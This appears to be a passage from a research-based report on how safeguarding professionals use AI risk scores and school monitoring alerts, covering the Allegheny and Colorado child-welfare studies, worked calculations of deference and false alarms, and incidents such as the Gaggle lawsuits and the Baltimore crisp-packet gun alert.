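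The most direct counter-evidence comes from real child protection work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that call screeners at one agency were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. In the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), social workers did not follow the scores mechanically. These professionals had information about the family besides the score, and they knew their decisions mattered. Green's evidence comes largely from other settings, so a DSL might do better than it suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions, as a DSL does.

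Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to have a person decide, since families are also owed someone who can listen and answer. This is a good reason to keep the decision with the DSL, but it doesn't justify the school telling parents that she will catch the tool's mistakes.

Green's argument is therefore much stronger against using human oversight to justify a doubtful tool than against letting humans make the decisions. A school can take the argument seriously and still keep its DSL's authority. Before buying a tool, the school could ask whether it would still want the tool if staff accepted most of its output.

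### What deference could cost

A calculation with invented figures shows why that question matters. Suppose 100 pupils are at risk. A DSL working alone misses 30 of them, and an AI tool working alone misses 20. If either can raise a concern, a pupil is missed only when both fail. If their mistakes are also independent, the DSL misses 30% of the 20 pupils the tool missed, so together they miss 6.

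Now suppose she accepts 80% of the tool's "no concern" results without looking at them. Of the 20 children the tool missed, she never examines 16. She looks at the other 4 and misses 30% of them, or about 1, which brings the total missed to about 17. By deferring to the tool, she loses most of the benefit of having two chances to notice, but she still misses fewer than the 30 she would miss alone.

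With a worse tool, the same habit leads her to miss more children than she would with no tool at all. If the tool misses 50 children and she examines every case, she still misses 15 of them. If she accepts 80% of its "no concern" results unexamined, she misses 43, made up of 40 whose cases she never examines and 3 whose cases she does.

The general formula for the number of children missed is *M* = *T* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*], where *T* is the number the tool misses, *d* is the share of "no concern" results that the DSL accepts without checking, and *h* is the share of children at risk whom she misses when she does check.

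| Share of "no concern" results accepted unexamined | Missed with a tool that misses 20 | Missed with a tool that misses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 15 |
| 40% | 12 | 29 |
| 80% | 17 | 43 |
| All | 20 | 50 |

With the worse tool, the DSL does worse than she would alone if she accepts more than about 43% of its "no concern" results without examining them. That rate is plausible. The students in Skitka's experiment missed as many unannounced events as if they had ignored the gauges for about 39% of them and been as watchful as the other group for the rest. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for DSLs.

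The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that the DSL and the tool miss children independently, because both often read the same record. If nobody wrote down what Callum said about breakfast, both are likely to miss him. If the DSL misses half of the children whom the better tool missed, instead of 30%, then 10 children are missed instead of 6, even if she examines every case.

The example also assumes that she acts on every correct alert. If she dismissed one in ten of the better tool's 80 correct alerts, she would miss another 8 children, so the best result would be 14 missed children instead of 6. For that tool, a little algorithm aversion would do nearly as much harm as a lot of deference.

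Her own miss rate stays at 30% throughout, but in practice it could rise if she lost the habit of reading files, or fall if the tool gave her more time for the hard ones. The cases she doesn't examine are also no different from the rest. If she were good at choosing which "no concern" results to doubt, she could skip most of them and still find many of the children the tool missed.

Finally, the calculation ignores false alarms, so a tool that flagged every pupil would get a perfect score. False alarms worry families and take up time that a DSL needs to examine the other cases.

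## Risk scores used by child protection agencies

The best field evidence on how professionals use AI advice about children comes from child protection agencies in the United States, some of which have shown staff a risk score since 2016. Their staff have resisted wrong scores better than the laboratory experiments suggest. In one trial, children appeared to come to less harm when staff could see a score. But other tools have performed badly, and the agencies with good results gave their staff support that a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) often lacks.

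### How the Allegheny score works

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. If Callum lived there, his teacher would ring the child protection hotline. A call screener would write down what the teacher had noticed, look up the family in the county's databases and then run the tool, which links records on everyone named in the referral, including earlier child welfare contacts, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health treatment.

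The original version used two models trained on referrals from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the probability that the county would remove a child from home, and the other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of past cases at each score. Staff saw only the family's highest score. If Callum scored 9 for removal and 12 for a new report, and his sister scored 15 and 11, the screener would see 15.

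The screener then recommends whether to send the referral for investigation ("screen it in") or screen it out, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor can still override this. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence their conclusions about the family. The department describes the tool as a complement to human judgement in an office that makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

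Even a child with the highest possible risk score may be more likely to stay at home than to be removed. In a similar tool that a Colorado county tested, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal within two years, and the highest score, 20, meant a 48% chance. These models also predict what the agency will do rather than whether someone is harming the child. If an agency has removed too many children from poor families in the past, a model can predict more of the same and still look accurate.

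### The fault that showed staff wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing some wrong scores. When the tool looked up a family's records, it sometimes got a zero for things that had happened. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors on purpose as an experiment on real families.

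The study covered 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 for which staff had seen a score and had a real choice. Staff clearly used the tool. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among the cases that the model rated at highest risk of removal.

Staff did not follow every score, however.

| What staff saw | Share they sent for investigation |
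|---|---|
| "Mandatory screen-in" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the true score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when it was correct or too high | About 30% |

When the tool had underestimated a case, staff were about twice as likely to investigate it as other cases with the same displayed score, so they were not simply obeying the number. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency went on to offer services in more than half of those the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

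This is good evidence that people don't simply stop thinking once a computer gives them an answer. Falsely low scores, the most dangerous kind of error, did not reassure these workers the way the aid's silence had reassured the students in Skitka's laboratory. The workers also overrode a third of the "mandatory" labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

The fault did not affect cases at random, though, which limits what the comparison can prove. The underestimated cases may have been more worrying in ways that any competent screener would have noticed. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so researchers cannot work out which earlier cases it would have affected. In 2022 the same three researchers published a longer analysis, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which accounted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. They again found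 that staff avoided omission errors, but they were less sure about commission errors.

Their doubt came from 41 cases that wrongly carried the "mandatory" label. Staff investigated these less often than correctly labelled cases, but apparently more often than similar cases with no label. The investigations were also less likely to lead to services. So staff may have partly resisted the wrong label but still been swayed by it. With 41 cases, this is only a hint, but a school should take it seriously before buying software that requires a senior colleague's approval to close a "high concern" alert.

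Staff were also well placed to catch this fault because the tool was misreading records they could open themselves, and many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. If the records themselves had been wrong, staff would have had much less information to help them spot the error.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of screening at a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a case for investigation. This doesn't show which group was right, since the newer workers may have been deferring to the tool or the senior ones may have been investigating too many families. But an agency cannot assume that future staff will correct the tool's errors as its first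 users did.

### Whether staff made the algorithm fairer

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared staff decisions in Allegheny County with the decisions the tool would have made by itself. They reported that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

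In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis. The researchers' identifier for individual children contained errors, and there was a better way to exclude families with open cases. The county sent new data, and two days later Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of children in the main analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

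| Who decided (corrected figures) | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held, but another did not. The original paper had found the tool 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff who used it. With the new data it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the analysis can show which is better. A change in how the researchers cleaned the data reversed the result, which is a good reason not to settle the matter with a single accuracy figure.

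The finding that survived has two limits. Staff decisions had a much smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced, but the gap was nearly the same before the tool was introduced. Staff kept the tool from making the gap worse, but this does not show that they used it to make decisions fairer. The comparison also assumes that following the tool alone would have led to many more investigations. The longer analysis of the fault avoids this problem by keeping the total number of investigations the same. On that basis, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases, while staff investigated 62% and 53%. The tool's gap is still larger, at 15 percentage points compared with 9, but the difference is smaller than in the original comparison.

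Whether a smaller racial gap means better decisions depends on which children staff chose to leave out. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by some of the same researchers, reports one worker's explanation that a prison sentence from ten years ago had nothing to do with a family's life today. That is often a sensible reason to discount a high score, but it also reduces the racial gap wherever the police have imprisoned more Black parents, whether or not the worker had fairness in mind.

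### What call screeners know that the score does not

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The staff described what the score left out. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had counted the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was staying with the family, and the tool had no record of the visit. Staff sent that case for investigation.

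The screeners also considered why someone was calling. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to both parents may conclude that the reports reflect their quarrel rather than any danger to the child. Since 2018 the tool has used some information about the current allegation, but only in broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", which would not preserve a detail like Callum's remark about making his sister's breakfast.

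These accounts help to explain how staff could spot wrong scores, but they don't show that staff were usually right. One case in the inquiries that Munro analysed involved a social worker who dismissed neighbours' repeated allegations about a girl who was in danger. A correct override and a disastrous one can sound much the same to colleagues, because in both the worker gives a reason for discounting the reports.

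Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would enter information selectively to get the score they wanted. They taught themselves by betting on what a score would be before running the tool, and sometimes by running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their guesses were often good, but scores still surprised them. Despite their experience, they probably would not have met the Information Commissioner's Office's draft standard for a reviewer's training.

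Distrust of scores that miss the context also appears outside Allegheny. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare work elsewhere in the United States, found the same complaint in 14 interviews (70%).

### The Colorado trial

None of the Allegheny research shows whether children were better off. The best source on that question is a randomised trial by the economists Grimon and Mills, described in the February 2026 version of *Better Together?*. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

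Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which of the latest referrals to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores the team could see or to a control group with no score. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The score, from 1 to 20, used the family's history but not the current allegation to estimate the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams could ignore the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

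Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which the agency's decisions affect much less than they affect removals. There were about 17 hospital visits for injury per 100 children in the control group and about 13 in the group with scores, a fall of 21%. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068). The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This is promising evidence of a benefit, but another trial could easily find a smaller one.

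Staff investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score and, surprisingly, having it did not make them more likely to investigate children who scored highly. Yet they seem to have chosen better with it. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children sent by teams with the score, compared with 6% in the control group. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also later had fewer worrying hospital visits, though this result was less certain.

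The most likely explanation is that the score saved the team some work by condensing the family's history into a number, so staff could spend more of the meeting on what had changed. When staff had a score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and, for children with a long history, more often used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the team to think about the family's past.

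They also calculated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, which the law did not allow them to test. Under assumptions that favoured the tool, the children would have done slightly worse than with staff and tool together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving staff this score than for any claim that staff with a score are better than the score alone.

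Some findings weakened as Grimon and Mills checked their work. In an earlier draft, they reported that staff with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children, but this result came from including 544 children whose teams had never used the tool. Earlier versions also gave strong statistical support for smaller differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, but that support disappeared when they corrected a software problem. The trial included only 170 Black children, too few for firm conclusions about race. It is also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, Rhema Vaithianathan. The researchers registered their main hospital measures in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results, but the combined index was not among them.

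### When staff decide before they see the score

The experience of nearby Douglas County, Colorado, was much less encouraging. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 referrals, held soon after the county introduced a similar tool. A randomly chosen share of the teams had access to the score, and they looked at it only after discussing a case and reaching a view.

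Workers changed their decision because of the score only twice, both times towards looking more closely at the child. In a case of possible physical abuse, a score of 16 led a worker to take ambiguous evidence about cuts more seriously. In a case of alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about leaving the matter to colleagues who already had an open case.

Staff generally welcomed a score that matched their view and treated one that did not as a mistake. The researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. When a score differed, staff usually said the tool had given too much weight to old events or did not account for the context. One worker called the middling scores "useless" because the team had to either investigate or not.

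This looks like selective adherence, but it may also have been good judgement, since the tool left out the current allegation and the transcripts don't show how the children fared. A team with good reasons for rejecting scores would produce transcripts similar to those of a team with a closed mind. If a check changes almost nothing, an agency should at least find out whether its team has good reasons for rejecting the scores.

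The order of events may explain part of the difference between the two counties. In the trial county, teams heard the allegation, looked at the score and then discussed the case, so the score could shape what they talked about. In Douglas County, teams saw the score after most of the discussion, which protected their independent view but may also have removed most of the benefit. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two counties differed in other ways.

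### Scores that failed and tools that agencies dropped

Results in England were much worse. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, tested whether machine learning could predict outcomes for children already known to four English councils. None of its models met the accuracy standard the researchers had set beforehand. On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and about six in ten of their flags were false alarms. The tests used past cases, so they did not affect decisions about any family. The poor results are probably partly because a single council has far fewer past cases to learn from than the Colorado developers, who used about 500,000 child referrals from across the state.

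In 2024, Danish researchers published an audit of an algorithm intended to help caseworkers assess concerns about children. They found inconsistent scores, age discrimination, and "leakage", a flaw in training or testing that makes a model look more accurate than it is. They advised against using the algorithm. Caseworkers cannot make up for these flaws by being careful, because the score they would be checking cases against means very little.

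The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, made a different criticism of the Allegheny tool in 2023. It argued that choices that look technical, such as which records to count and how to present the score, are decisions about public policy. One example is the choice to show only a family's highest score. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance of at least one score that high would be 15% for a family with one child and 48% for a family with four. Siblings' scores are closely related, so the real difference is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to be shown with a high score. A screener deciding about one family cannot correct for this and may not know about it.

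Older risk scores, which caseworkers fill in by hand, can contradict the caseworkers' own notes. In the Washington State records that Saxena and colleagues analysed, the form often showed no risk where the notes described some. The reverse also happened on one item. Among children whose notes indicated no risk from being unable to protect themselves, the form showed moderate or high risk in 45% of cases. Developers have since used data from such forms to build newer algorithms, so these contradictions can carry over without anyone in a later meeting knowing.

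Oregon stopped using its screening tool in June 2022. Grimon and Mills cite this as an example of states holding back from such tools because of concerns about bias. Oregon's decision shows that an agency can withdraw a tool that staff already use, though it is not evidence of how well the tool worked.

### Which tools are still in use

A 2021 ACLU survey found that 26 US states had considered predictive tools for child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). In May 2024, Allegheny County was still running its tool and listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas, among the places with similar ones. Eiermann and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many US counties, including most major metropolitan areas, now use risk scores.

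The federal government has also become more supportive of these tools. FREOPP, a think tank that favours them, reports that the Administration for Children and Families, the federal child welfare agency, published a brief in March 2026 on the opportunities the tools offer for child safety. Even FREOPP says that trained professionals should still make the final decisions.

The broadest evaluation so far, Eiermann (2024), is less encouraging. It used data on more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. After agencies adopted the tools, the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment fell by around 1%. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among high-risk children and those from poorer families. The tools did not reduce the likelihood of confirmed maltreatment later. Eiermann stresses that the effects varied between counties.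 Confirmed maltreatment is a less direct measure of harm than a hospital visit, so these findings do not contradict the Colorado trial. But they suggest that an agency that buys a similar tool should not assume it will get the trial's results.

### How far this applies to a school

These call screeners made their best corrections using facts that the tool did not have. A DSL can usually find out more of those facts than a screener, who often has only one phone call and a set of records.

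In most other respects, the screeners were in a better position than a DSL. They considered possible abuse every working day. If a DSL makes two decisions a week about whether to refer a child, she makes 78 in a 39-week school year, which is about what the whole Allegheny office makes in a day. Many of those decisions will be straightforward, so she gets far less practice than the screeners at spotting a serious mistake by the software.

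The agencies also involved other people in the decision. Allegheny has a supervisor for every case, and everyone on the Colorado teams had to agree. A DSL in a small primary school may be deciding alone between lessons while her deputy is teaching. If she accepts a wrong "low concern" label, there may be nobody responsible for questioning her decision.

The tools also differ. A number from 1 to 20 is crude, but the screeners knew that it was mostly about the past, and they could compare it with the call they had just heard. A fluent summary of Callum's file mixes past and present, so it is less obvious what the DSL needs to add. The Allegheny staff also kept the original records and the habit of reading them, which probably allowed them to notice when the score was wrong. A school that buys a summary tool to save its DSL from reading files would be removing that habit.

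## AI monitoring alerts in schools

Call screeners in Allegheny County saw a risk score only after somebody had rung the hotline about a child. In a school, a monitoring alert may be the first that any adult hears of a problem. A designated safeguarding lead (DSL) can therefore make every decision about the alerts she receives and still have little say over which children the software flags. Under official guidance, English schools should have some form of monitoring. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* cites a survey in which nearly 90% of American teachers said that their school tracked pupils' activity in 2021–22.

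### From a search to an alert

Suppose Callum types "mum won't wake up what do I do" into his school laptop at ten at night. Monitoring software first has to capture the words. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools. GoGuardian and Lightspeed Systems said they install software on school devices, while Gaggle, Securly and also GoGuardian said they work through pupils' school accounts. Twelve of the 14 companies said they monitor pupils around the clock, so most would be monitoring when Callum typed his message.

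Some products capture text that the pupil never sends. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reports a student journalist's account of two pupils at a Florida school who typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it, but Lightspeed's software still detected it.

Next, the software classifies what it has captured. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reports that GoGuardian first matched text against a word list, which produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, so it added AI techniques that it said were more accurate. A word list that flags Callum's search might also flag a pupil who writes that their laptop "won't wake up". A trained model is more likely to tell the two apart. Ten of the 14 companies told customers that they used AI for this step, and the other four described automatic flagging without explaining how it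 worked.

The software may then grade how serious the danger seems, which affects how quickly somebody hears about it. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021), by Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, describes the grades used by Bark, another American supplier. A "severe" alert covers a pupil's own statement about a recent or imminent suicide attempt or self-harm. Material the pupil only viewed on the same subject gets a lower grade. Callum's search is hard to place on any such scale because his mother may need an ambulance or may have come home from a night shift.

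At some companies, an employee then checks what the software has flagged. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that Gaggle sends a screenshot to its reviewers and alerts the school if they confirm that the problem might be serious. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school staff, and in rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the pupil. The company says its reviewers are trained safety professionals. Pupils who are suing a school district in Kansas allege that Gaggle outsources the work to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database. Only six of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined reported having a human review team.

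Finally, the school receives an alert with the pupil's name and the flagged content.

Smoothwall and Senso, two suppliers to UK schools, follow a similar sequence. Smoothwall's monitoring product records what pupils type and view, and schools can pay for its moderators to check the results before staff see them. Senso matches text against keyword libraries and saves a screenshot for staff to review. A designated safeguarding lead needs to know which kind of service her school has bought. If she has no alerts on Monday morning, the software may have flagged nothing over the weekend, or a moderator may have dismissed everything it flagged.

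### What schools found when they counted

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis reported by Lurye. They took the other 400 or so more seriously. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would be a considerable benefit even with this many false alarms. But if Gaggle screened these alerts as it describes, human reviewers had already let through around 800 non-issues.

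The principal's office called in pupils from a photography class because Gaggle had wrongly detected nudity in their photos. The photos had already disappeared from their school accounts, so only pupils who had kept copies elsewhere could show that the software was wrong. Another pupil triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff also struggled with the number of alerts. Soon after the district introduced Gaggle, its superintendent said that poor training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

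In one year, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At one arts school, it issued alerts about roughly one in four pupils, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction. Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for possible suicide risk and almost 800 for possible threats. Bryan and Lurye found that many alerts were serious but many others were false, including one about an essay on the importance of consent. One counsellor in the district received three or four alerts a month, few enough to look into each one properly.

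The district had accidentally sent the reporters links to almost 3,500 of these documents, which included pupils' names and had no password protection. At least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school staff. An alert can therefore harm a pupil even if the adult who reads it is kind and takes no further action. But some staff find even a false alarm useful. A counsellor in Vancouver said it gave her a reason to meet a pupil she didn't know.

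Alerts in American schools can also bring in the police. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said the context showed it was no threat. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little room to consider the context. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities sent a pupil to hospital for an involuntary mental health examination. Some of those examinations may have saved a life, but nobody has published what happened to the pupils afterwards.

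In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 44% of teachers reported that police had contacted at least one pupil at their school because of something monitoring software flagged. The survey relied on what teachers knew or remembered, so it shows that police contact is fairly common but not how often an alert leads to it.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when the software is good

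Take a school of 1,000 pupils, 10 of whom are at serious risk. Suppose the software flags 8 of those 10 and, wrongly, 3% of the other 990, which is about 30 pupils. The DSL receives about 38 alerts, and 8 of them are right. The share of alerts that are right is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the proportion of pupils at risk (1%), *s* is the share of those pupils whom the software flags (80%) and *f* is the share of other pupils whom it flags by mistake (3%). The answer is about 21%.

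The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many of a school's pupils are at serious risk. If only 2 pupils in 1,000 were at serious risk, about 5% of the same software's alerts would be correct, compared with about 58% if 50 in 1,000 were. An English primary school therefore cannot use the Lawrence result of roughly one in three to predict its own rate, even if it buys the same product.

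A supplier could truthfully describe the software in the first example as 97% accurate, because it is right about 968 of the 1,000 pupils. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. Sumner and colleagues report that Bark's models classify severe alerts with more than 95% accuracy. That figure is for pieces of text rather than pupils, so it isn't directly comparable with the 97%, but neither figure shows how many of a school's alerts will be false or how many children at risk the software will miss. A school needs to know both.

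Somebody also has to choose how sensitive the software is. The table shows three invented settings for the same school, assuming the DSL spends half an hour on each alert.

| Setting | Alerts | Right | False | Children missed | DSL's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 6 of the 10, and 1% of the rest | 16 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 hours |
| Flags 8 of the 10, and 3% of the rest | 38 | 8 | 30 | 2 | 19 hours |
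| Flags 9 of the 10, and 8% of the rest | 88 | 9 | 79 | 1 | 44 hours |

The first setting misses the most children, but it would look best to the DSL because more than a third of her alerts would be right and she would have time for all of them. The Lawrence district changed its settings to reduce false alerts, but the number of alerts cannot show whether the software improved or began to miss more pupils.

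Review by the supplier's staff has a similar effect. Suppose moderators check the 38 alerts in the middle row and discard 20 of the 30 false ones and 1 of the 8 correct ones. The DSL then receives 17 alerts, of which 7 are correct. The share of correct alerts roughly doubles, from 21% to 41%, which makes the service look better, but it now misses three children instead of two.

### What nobody outside the companies can check

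Lurye found that suppliers do not disclose their rates of false alerts, so the public can learn them only where schools do their own counting. Missed cases are even harder to count. A supplier knows which flags its reviewers dismissed and could in principle find out what happened to those pupils. It does not know about a child at risk who never typed anything, and the school may not either.

The number of serious alerts a supplier sent does not show how many lives monitoring saved, because some of the pupils involved might have told a friend or survived without an alert. To estimate the number of lives saved, researchers would have to compare pupils in similar schools with and without monitoring. As of March 2025, Bryan and Lurye had found no independent research showing that monitoring reduced suicide or violence. School officials told them that they did not measure whether the software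 worked but believed it had saved lives.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, a 2023 study by the American research organisation RAND, similarly found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. RAND interviewed parents, advocates and school staff, who were worried about data protection and the lack of research on accuracy, but the study also found that the tools could help prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive. Interviews can show how a school uses its alerts, but not whether fewer children come to harm. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, told the reporters that extra alerts would not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

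The study by Sumner and colleagues is peer-reviewed and much larger, but it tested a different question, whether earlier alerts were associated with later severe ones. Researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Bark compared 227 pupils who had triggered a severe alert with 1,135 others from the same schools who used their accounts about as much. They looked at eight kinds of earlier alert, such as cyberbullying, depression and drugs. The odds of a later severe alert were about 79 times as high for pupils with at least five kinds as for pupils with none (95% confidence interval 34 to 180).

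This suggests a DSL should take a pattern of different alerts about one pupil more seriously than any single alert. But Bark's own software identified both the warning signs and the outcome. Although reviewers confirmed the severe alerts, nobody checked hospital records, so the study cannot show how many suicidal pupils the software missed. A pupil who attempted suicide without writing about it on a school account would not have counted as a case.

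Monitoring may also lead some pupils to hide their worries. A teenager in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her periods, after she learned about Gaggle. The Vancouver counsellor who praised the software for catching suicide and self-harm also said that pupils find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. But a pupil in the Seattle area who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that a member of staff would read what they typed. Nobody knows whether more pupils use monitoring to ask for help or stop writing about their worries because of it.

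An alert also does little good if the school does not act on what it knows. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, 168 of them for harassment. After a pupil who had faced relentless bullying died by suicide that year, a federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to reports of sexual harassment that some families had made directly to the school.

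### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging that its monitoring violated their rights to privacy and press freedom. In April 2026 a federal judge let claims against the district proceed under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which restricts searches. She dismissed the claims of pupils who had graduated, because the district no longer monitored them.

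The district had meanwhile replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it publicly, and argued that this ended the case. The judge disagreed, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees because it had delayed handing over public records about the monitoring and had not acted in good faith. The jury trial is set for January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*), so the court has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful.

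The district says in its defence that it restricted nobody's speech, partly because the school gave pupils access to Microsoft 365, which neither Gaggle nor ManagedMethods monitored, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. That gap matters for safeguarding whatever the jury decides, because staff who saw no alert about a worried pupil could not take reassurance from that without knowing whether the pupil was using Microsoft 365.

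### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection system, which was connected to the school's cameras, flagged the crisp packet as a gun. The Baltimore Banner published the school district's timeline of the incident.

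| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | The school system's safety staff and a state official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station |
| 7.23 pm | Police arrive |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. He and three other teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials in November 2026.

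People checked the alert at least twice before the police arrived. According to the pupils' complaint, as summarised in *Omnilert* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the company's reviewers missed the mistake and passed the alert on. The school system's reviewers then looked at the picture, saw that the software was wrong and overrode it within two minutes, which is what people hope human oversight will do.

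The next step failed because the cancellation did not stop people who already had the alert from acting on it. Omnilert's alerts also went to staff in the school building "for awareness". A spokesperson for the school system told Campus Safety that the principal did not know the reviewers had cancelled this one (*Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*). The complaint alleges that she sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active. The police responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds much more certain than an unconfirmed alert from a camera system.

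The lawsuit names individual school officials, but I think it is hard to fault the principal, because a principal who believes that somebody outside her school has a gun should tell the police. She had a picture that gave her a reason to act, and apparently nobody told her that the reason no longer applied. The school system and Omnilert both said that the technology had worked as intended. The school system responded mainly by reminding staff of the procedures at their annual training, so a good deal still depends on what staff remember when they are frightened.

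Monitoring alerts, like gun detection alerts, often go to several people. Suppose an alert about Callum's search goes to the DSL, her deputy and Callum's head of year. The DSL talks to Callum, learns that his mother had come off a night shift and closes the alert, but the head of year, who still has the email, rings the police that evening. Alternatively, each of the three might assume that another has dealt with it, so nobody talks to Callum.

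### What pupils tell chatbots

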